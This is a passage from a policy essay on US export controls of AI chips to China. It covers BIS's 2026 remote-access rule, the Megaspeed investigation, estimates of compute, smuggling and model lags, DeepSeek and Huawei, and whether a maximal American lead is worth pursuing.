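In 2009 BIS took the view that renting out a computer is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, a company in Shanghai that sends its data to a computer in Malaysia and gets back a trained model has not received a chip. BIS did not abandon this view altogether. Its new rule controls shipments of chips to a data centre according to how the data centre will use them.

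The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides on applications case by case. The threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A company with 760 H100s could train a model like GPT-3 in about twelve days but would need around ten years to train one that takes 10²⁶ operations. ByteDance had planned a lease in Malaysia with room for some 450,000 H100s, about 600 times the threshold.

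An operator can't avoid the requirement by splitting chips between linked sites, because BIS counts them together. Two sites that each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers are below the threshold separately, but both are over it if a network lets them share work as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also points out that the control still applies after a chip's first sale. An operator that bought chips for a Malaysian bank and later wants to rent them to Alibaba needs a licence for the change. The control applies even if a foreign manufacturer has built the American chip into its own server.

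Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS was unsure of its power over chips that had lawfully left the United States, and was relying on the operators' need for more chips. Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's claims about the legal status of these arrangements are contestable.

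The biggest exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see online. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat. The exception lets ByteDance keep running TikTok's feed on foreign chips. It will be hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and the company renting out the chips has to find out which its customer is doing.

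The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with American parent companies are exempt, as long as the seller files regular reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

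Finally, BIS tightened the factory checks of January 2025. The change affects chip designers without BIS approval if they or their parent companies are in countries that need a licence for AI chips. These designers now have fewer quick ways to show that a chip is not a restricted AI chip, such as a transistor count by a trusted packaging company. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries. 이형두 (2026), a reporter for South Korea's *Electronic Times*, wrote that the change would also affect Samsung's chip factories and Korean packaging companies, which had used the faster route for orders from such designers.

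### How it compares with the diffusion rule

The November rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. It overlaps with the older rule less than its late arrival as a "replacement" might suggest:

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exemptions for 18 allies | Countries that needed one before 2025, and five more |
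| Country caps | About 50,000 H100s through 2027 for most countries | None |
| American companies abroad | At most 25% of their AI computing power in capped countries and 7% in any one | No such limits; reports on chips for the five countries |
| Companies from close allies | Could apply for nearly the same status as American ones | Need licences in the five countries |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Approved operators could not train models above 10²⁶ operations for them | Licence for any data centre above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems |
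| Safeguards at data centres | Guards, staff screening and inspections for approved operators | Checks on who customers are and who owns them |
| Model weights | Licence for closed models above 10²⁶ operations | No control |
| AI chips made abroad with American technology | Covered worldwide | Still covered worldwide |

A Polish cloud company could again buy 150,000 H100s without US permission, provided that it did not rent many of them to Chinese companies. This removed the diffusion rule's worst diplomatic defect, its caps on allies under no suspicion. Oracle, which had complained about the 7% limit because of its plans in Malaysia, could build there as long as its suppliers filed reports. But a Japanese company in Malaysia was arguably worse off, because it now needed licences for its chips, whereas under Biden's rule it could have applied for a status that covered all its foreign data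 centres.

The November rule is better targeted at keeping American computing power from China. The diffusion rule limited how many chips Malaysia could have and mostly ignored who rented them, whereas the new rule is based on who the customer is. The main drawback of the change is that it gives up Biden's other aim, keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. India can now host a cluster of any size, and an American developer can send the weights of a secret model there without the licence that the deleted control required.

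The rule is also hard to reconcile with the H200 decision. A Chinese company could get permission to own thousands of H200s in Beijing, while a data centre in Johor needed permission to rent the same company 800 of them. The two policies are consistent only if the government cares more about approving each large user than about China's total computing power.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, provided Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. That business was legal before November 2026. American officials suspected that the company had also diverted advanced chips into China, which would have broken the export rules. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the government's account of its response.

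The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation. Singapore confirmed that it had also investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory to Malaysia. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments still said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred".

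Bessent had complained the week before that Commerce was late to restrict exports of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. Nvidia's own list binds only Nvidia, so until the government acted, other suppliers could still legally sell to Megaspeed unless they knew of a violation. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. If his explanation is right, the trade truce caused the delay, and stricter rules would not have prevented it.

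### Licences and bills in December 2026

By December 2026, China could not buy Blackwell or Rubin chips unless BIS made an unlikely exception to its presumption of denial. It could still buy H200s if both governments agreed, because the November rule did not change the January terms. Data-centre operators abroad were deciding whether to apply for licences to keep their Chinese customers, and companies had until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

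Members of Congress wanted to put more of this into law. The House had passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule did part of this, but the bill would give BIS clearer authority to control the renting itself, which would help if a cloud company challenged the rule in court. A statute would also be harder for a later president to drop than a regulation.

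Senators were considering several other measures, according to the Associated Press. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, which might have delayed or stopped the H200 sales. Another would ask the Commerce Department to track chips after export. Investigators had lacked this kind of information about Megaspeed's chips. A third would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, whereas Sullivan had relied on negotiation. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress did not pass by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ended.

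## Whether the controls widened the American lead

The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. By late 2026 the United States had about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and Nvidia was producing about 25 times as much a year as Huawei. But the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only a few months. The controls covered chips and the machines that make them, so they could affect models only indirectly. American companies were spending far more than Chinese ones, which would have produced a gap in computing power even without the controls.

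### Computing power

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The measure leaves out memory, so an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the April 2025 ban. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, counts them as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

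Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a count, based on customs records, in which 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. The gap in ownership is wider. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips, and neither figure counts the chips Chinese companies rent abroad as China's.

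Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts from allegations in court cases and press investigations that about 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted by the end of 2025. Most of these come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and reporters found that Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for false allegations and guessed that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

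The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected.

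Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI took its number of sellers from CNAS, and an analyst at ChinaTalk used the CNAS total as the starting point for another estimate. An error in the CNAS work could have affected all three.

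Trade statistics provide a separate check. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Much of this could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a price that fits AI servers. The paper puts the value of these shipments at $11 billion or more in 2026.

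They also say, based partly on private sources, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This is equivalent to about a million H100s, since each needs 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. That figure is within Epoch AI's range, but it covers a period ending almost a year later.

Rented chips are even harder to count, because cloud companies do not publish who uses them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came three weeks before the November rule on remote access. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, narrowed the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million. The November rule does not stop Chinese companies from running data centres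 in the United States and using them from abroad, which Nanos and colleagues note is legal.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total compute, including smuggled and rented chips. Counting chips gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and adding up what Chinese companies would need for their work gave 2.8 million. The second estimate's author concedes that both could be wrong by similar amounts.

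In December 2026 Rhodium Group forecast how this gap would change under two policies. Under the transactional one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud companies. Under the strict one, the government enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms:

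| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference by 2030 only if Chinese factories do badly, because factories that do well can replace much of what China would otherwise smuggle, rent or import. Rhodium Group doesn't expect Trump to adopt either policy in pure form, because he worries about Chinese retaliation and his advisers keep changing. It also thinks neither policy would make sense while smuggling and unregulated rental continue.

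### The best models

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, while the best American models are closed. Comparing open models with closed ones is therefore a rough way to compare China with the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open model, using a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

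Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, Barry judged the Chinese model GLM-5.3 the best open model in cybersecurity. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

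The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on public questions, or on similar ones, without improving it as much at anything else, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

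These tests cover only models that companies have released. Raschka points out that American laboratories may have had a model that could reach a given score long before they sold one. The measured lag therefore depends partly on when companies release their models, and it would shrink if American companies held back their best models for longer, even if Chinese companies made no progress.

The measurements also show no clear trend that the controls could explain. Among the best-known Chinese models in Raschka's data, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026, and K3's successor was 64 days behind. On the 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around the time of R1. The measurements are consistent only in putting the lag at less than a year, and none shows the steady widening that a fixed limit on chips was supposed to produce.

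### How a wide gap in chips can go with a narrow gap in models

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used in AI grows 4.6-fold a year, and that better methods let developers do the same work with a third as much computing power each year. By these estimates, the amount of work developers can do grows 13.8-fold a year.

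At that pace, progress amounts to a sevenfold gain in about nine months. A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power can therefore match what the leader does today about nine months from now, provided that its own chips and methods improve as fast. A twentyfold disadvantage means a delay of about fourteen months. These rates are rough and have probably changed since early 2025, and a national total is a poor guide to how many chips any one laboratory has. But the calculation shows why a sevenfold gap need not put China many years behind.

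Chinese developers have also found ways to use fewer chips. Most now build models that use only a small share of their parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to process each word fragment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion at a time, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. This design reduces the arithmetic needed for training, which is commonly estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. For LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, the estimate is 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. It would be 33 times higher if the model used all of its 1.6 trillion parameters for every fragment.

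If Moonshot used as much text as Meituan, training Kimi K3 took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 H100s could do this in about two weeks. China has many times that number of chips, enough for a final training run. But Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. Developers use the rest for experiments and for refining the model afterwards, and they need still more chips to serve their users.

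More efficient methods do not close the gap by themselves, because American companies can use them on more chips. DeepSeek published most of its methods, and CSIS reports that American firms were soon adapting them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training better models.

A follower can save more through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Suppose an American company spends months of computing on working out how to make its model solve hard programming problems. A Chinese company can buy access to the finished model, collect a million worked solutions and use them to teach its own model much of the same skill at a small fraction of the cost. Chip controls don't prevent this. Distillation is more useful for staying close behind the leader than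 for getting ahead, because it requires a better model to copy from. It is hard to tell from outside how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, because the same answers could have come from the developer's own experiments.

Chinese companies have also gained access to Nvidia chips by legally renting them overseas. BIS began to map how they did this after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The controls also take years to have their full effect, because chips that a company bought before a ban keep working afterwards.

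The chip shortage may show up more in sales than in test scores. A company can train a model once and publish it, but it needs more chips to serve each extra customer. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Low prices and weaker demand in China could explain much of the gap. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that revenue will decide whether open models can keep up, because it pays for the next model.

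### DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows how these explanations work together. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which had long used AI to trade shares. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, then the best AI chips on the market. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many. The purchases were legal because the United States did not restrict the A100 until August 2022.

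SemiAnalysis later estimated what DeepSeek and High-Flyer owned. CSIS gives the numbers:

| Chip | Sold to China without a licence | Estimated stock |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until August 2022 | 10,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | Until April 2025 | 30,000 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 |

If the estimate is right, five-sixths of the chips were types that companies could buy legally in China. The H100s would have been contraband, so DeepSeek would have good reason to hide them. DeepSeek says it trained V3, its December 2024 model, entirely on H800s. The technology analyst Ben Thompson found this believable because many of DeepSeek's methods reduce communication between chips, which was the H800's weakness. These methods would make less sense for a company that could rely on H100s, but they do not prove that DeepSeek had none.

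DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which covers only the final run. SemiAnalysis put the spending on servers alone at $1.63 billion. Many people mistook the $5.6 million for evidence that advanced AI had become cheap and that the controls had failed. V3 scored 94.1 on a combined test. SemiAnalysis gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months old by then, 95.5 on the same test.

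CSIS concludes that DeepSeek's success largely reflects the flaws of the October 2022 rule, and the dates support this. Former officials told CSIS that people in the government clearly saw the problem by December 2022, but sales of the A800 and H800 stayed legal until October 2023. V3 is good evidence that the first rule was badly written, but weak evidence of what a Chinese company could have done if the government had banned the H800 from the start.

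Liang has consistently said that the shortage of chips holds his company back. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had "never been the problem", but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each half as efficient.

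In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked. They quote him as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. That is close to the fourteen months that Epoch AI's growth rates imply, though the match may be luck. Neither he nor the company has confirmed the minutes, but *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after the remarks spread, which would be odd if the remarks were invented.

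Liang had already described the shortage in 2024, when he was not raising money. He repeated the point in 2026, when he had a reason to stress it because he was asking investors for money to buy chips. By then money had become a problem as well. According to the minutes, the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all of the $7.4 billion it had just raised on computing. So the controls explain only part of DeepSeek's disadvantage, since an American start-up with the same budget could not train such a model either.

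According to the minutes, the company also had about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips or their equivalent, most of them delivered in the previous two months. SemiAnalysis's numbers from early 2025 come to about 28,000 H100-equivalents. The totals are fairly close, but the delivery dates are hard to reconcile. Either SemiAnalysis counted too many chips, High-Flyer kept most of them for itself, or Liang was not telling his investors everything.

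### Huawei's chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's AI chips with Nvidia's. Its central estimates leave Huawei far behind in both quantity and quality:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |

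Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the high end of the range. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines.

Epoch AI based its figure of 1.5 million chips on how many Huawei could supply with memory. About 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories make in large quantities, and 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the rest use newly smuggled stacks. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. The ban may therefore have its greatest effect two years after BIS issued it. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output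 could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China's position improves after that if its memory makers expand quickly. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The comparison leaves out China's other chip designers, such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025. It also understates Huawei's performance in some uses and overstates it in others. Cunningham estimates that about three Ascend 950s match one of Nvidia's GB300 chips at answering users, but that training takes eight to ten. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together, which requires more equipment and leads to more breakdowns. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with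 Huawei's engineers on hand, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also report that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

Meituan had more success with Chinese chips. It says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 of them, which Cunningham finds technically plausible, although the model is well below the best. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950s could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. A Chinese developer could wait 49 days for one run, but would find it much harder to accept a tenfold delay in each of the experiments that precede that run.

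### Whether the controls made China self-reliant

Critics say the controls drove China to build its own AI chips, while Sullivan replies that Beijing had set out to do so long before. The dates support Sullivan's account. In 2014 China created a national fund to invest in chip companies, and its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the H20 and the H200 after Washington had decided to allow them, so its wish for independence did not depend on the bans. The critics can answer that Beijing had learned from the bans how vulnerable it was.

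But the critics have the stronger argument here, because a government's plan does not make companies buy worse chips. As late as 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China, according to Epoch AI. The bans brought Huawei customers that the plan had not. They also gave Chinese laboratories a reason to find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, as users had done with Nvidia's. By 2026 DeepSeek was adapting its models to Huawei's chips and writing its programs in its own language to depend less on Nvidia's CUDA.

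The controls seem to have made Chinese companies want domestic chips sooner than they otherwise would have, but those on machines and memory also seem to have made the chips harder to produce. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so much of what looked like self-reliance was stockpiling and smuggling. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries. He said he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70% across the chip industry by 2028. Beijing had wanted to reach about that share by 2025.

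### What American companies lost

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they estimated that the suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers' profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced those customers with partners at home or in friendly countries.

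The $130 billion measures what investors expected, not lost sales, and expectations can be wrong. The study also concerns controls on particular customers, so it is better evidence about the Entity List than about the chip limits. But it supports Laskai and Sacks's worry that controls would leave American companies with less money for research.

How much Nvidia loses when it is barred from selling an AI chip to China depends on whether someone else will buy it. Its sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year after the October 2022 rule, while the A800 and H800 were still legal. When Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, as it often has since then, it can sell Microsoft the chips it cannot sell Alibaba, and the ban costs it little at first. The H20 was an exception, because Nvidia had designed it for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere. Among the toolmakers, Applied Materials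 still made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024, two years after the rule that was supposed to cut off advanced factories there. Both companies may lose more later if their former Chinese customers have become used to Chinese products.

### What the controls can take credit for

A wide gap does not prove that the controls caused it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. China's share of the world's computing power fell after 2022, but American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the same years. Liang named both the controls and China's lower investment as causes of the gap.

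Prices are better evidence, because they reflect what Chinese companies would have bought if they could. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Nobody would pay that if Huawei's chips were as good or Nvidia's were freely available. CSIS notes that there was hardly any large-scale demand for smuggling while the H800 was legal, whereas the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in the few months of 2025 when the H20 was banned. The controls clearly left Chinese companies with fewer chips than they wanted, at higher prices.

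It is uncertain how many fewer AI chips China has because of the controls. IFP (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could let up to a million H200s into China, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips that China could make that year. By Epoch AI's later and higher estimate of Huawei's production, a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output. On either estimate, the chips would add substantially to China's supply but leave the United States far ahead. Even in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, the United States has three to five times as much computing power as China in 2030. Much of the American lead in computing power therefore comes from American spending, and the controls make it larger.

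In chipmaking, the controls probably explain more of the American lead. Chinese firms could not buy EUV machines at any price, and Huawei would not be rationing HBM if it could order from Samsung. But SMIC was already years behind in October 2022. Its large-scale production was at a node that Intel had reached in 2014, and it was shipping 7-nanometre chips only in small volumes. The controls explain part of the present gap, mainly because they made it hard for SMIC to catch up.

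An effect on models is the hardest to find. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap in computing power, from six times to twelve. At the growth rates that CSIS cites, that would put Chinese models about three months further behind. Existing estimates of the lag range from three months to ten, depending on the test, so a real effect of that size might not show up in any of them.

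## Whether seeking the largest possible lead was the right aim

BIS drafted its first chip test poorly, which let Nvidia sell the H800 to China for months, but that mistake doesn't show whether the United States should have sought the largest possible lead. Officials explained this aim only briefly in 2022. They have defended it at more length since leaving office, though they don't entirely agree with one another.

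### What the former officials say now

Sullivan gave his fullest account in a summer 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said some very capable people had told him that AI able to transform the economy and warfare would arrive within a couple of years, while others thought it could take much longer. He did not know who was right, so he adopted the "planning assumption" that it could come soon.

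The argument resembles the case for buying insurance. If powerful AI is decades away, the controls have cost American companies some sales and strained relations with allies. If it arrives in 2028 and China has it first, the loss could be enormous, so even a modest chance of this can justify accepting those harms to prevent it. But the argument doesn't show that the lead should be as large as possible, just as a homeowner who accepts the case for insurance still has to decide how much to buy.

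"My view was always maximalist," Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier and used the performance-density test from the start. But he accepted that Sullivan had to balance concerns that a specialist in AI and chips could ignore. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, was more critical, telling a Senate committee that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough" to maintain and extend the lead (Chhabra 2025).

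In December 2024, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand", although her own department had banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China earlier that month. She was defending the CHIPS Act, and said its spending mattered more than export controls and that the United States would win by innovating faster. She was ranking two ways to stay ahead and did not propose lifting the controls, but people have quoted her remark as an admission that they had failed.

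The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Sullivan why the United States could sell chips to Gulf monarchies but not to China. Sullivan named four dangers:

- subsidised Chinese exports that undercut American factories
- pressure on foreigners' speech, as when Beijing punished the National Basketball Association in 2019 over a team manager's comment about Hong Kong
- Chinese malware in American water, power and pipeline systems
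- the largest peacetime military build-up in history, or close to it.

Limits on chip sales to China do little about its cheap exports. The other dangers have more to do with AI, since better models help both soldiers and hackers, and a world that relied on Chinese AI would give Beijing more power over what people say. These dangers are good reasons to want to be ahead of China, but they don't establish how large the lead should be.

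### Whether six months can matter

In *China, the United States, and the AI Race* (2025), Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned whether a short lead would matter. If the United States and China both build AI that surpasses human thinking, perhaps six months apart, he asked, what could happen in those six months to put the winner in a different position?

The best argument for seeking the largest possible lead is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead when they build a system that makes research ten times as fast. By the time Chinese laboratories build a similar one, the Americans have made progress that would previously have taken five years. Both countries then advance at the new speed, so China remains six months behind, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the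 old pace. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the gap equals one year of progress at the old pace.

In this case, each extra month of lead before the speed-up is worth many months afterwards, which is the strongest reason to seek the largest possible lead. The multiple of ten may be far too high, because research also needs chips and time for experiments. Chinese developers could also close some of the gap by training their own models on the answers of American ones.

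Rhodium Group considers the fundamental disagreement behind the debate over controls to be whether self-improvement could give the leader in AI a decisive advantage. Anthropic and many of those who favour strict controls think it could, while Jensen Huang and his allies see self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. Rhodium Group says that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may be close. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. Sullivan's planning assumption seems more plausible now than in 2022.

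But the argument depends heavily on timing. Labenz expected the controls to limit Chinese AI for the next few years, but was much less sure they would matter if powerful AI had not arrived by 2030, since China might have built its own chip industry by then. A government that expects slow progress has less reason to seek a very large lead, because the lead may shrink before it becomes useful.

### Room for caution

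Amodei had given another reason for a lead in an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025. He agreed with opponents of AI regulation that if American developers simply slowed down, China would overtake them. But he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. He called export controls his best guess at how to create such a lead, and admitted that the plan might be futile.

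The lead has never been that wide since he said this. Tests in 2026 put Chinese models about three to ten months behind, so spending six months would use up most or all of the lead. Amodei's September 2026 plan therefore also involves other countries. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each AI company, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

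In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recommends coordinating with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so he doesn't want to offer China chips in return. Rhodium Group explains that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something slows China too.

Chip controls alone would not slow China enough to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. At recent rates of progress, doubling the gap in computing power would add only about three months to China's delay, and adding a year would require a gap almost fourteen times as wide. Chinese developers might also slow down when American ones did, because they learn partly from American models, but they could still catch up. Most of the time would have to come from an agreement with Beijing.

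A lead over China also does not stop American companies from racing one another. If OpenAI delays a model for six months of testing and Google does not, OpenAI loses customers to Google however far behind DeepSeek is. Amodei treats coordination among these companies as a separate step, and says that parts of it need government support for legal reasons. In November 2026, four years after Sullivan's speech, Amodei was still only proposing a law to limit the speed of development. Buchanan had already pointed out this weakness, saying that a lead in computing power provides time and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points".

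### No level that China can accept

The goal of the largest possible lead has no stopping point, so Beijing gains little by accepting any particular limit. Under the old sliding scale, Chinese leaders may have resented the limits, but they knew roughly what technology they could expect to buy.

Chinese officials call the policy containment. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. That November, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he told Biden that stifling China's technological progress deprived its people of their right to development. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the commerce ministry described Amodei's essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated an executive's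 personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

Beijing wants the controls lifted and would probably make this charge against a milder policy too, but Sullivan's call for a lead with no upper limit made the charge harder to rebut.

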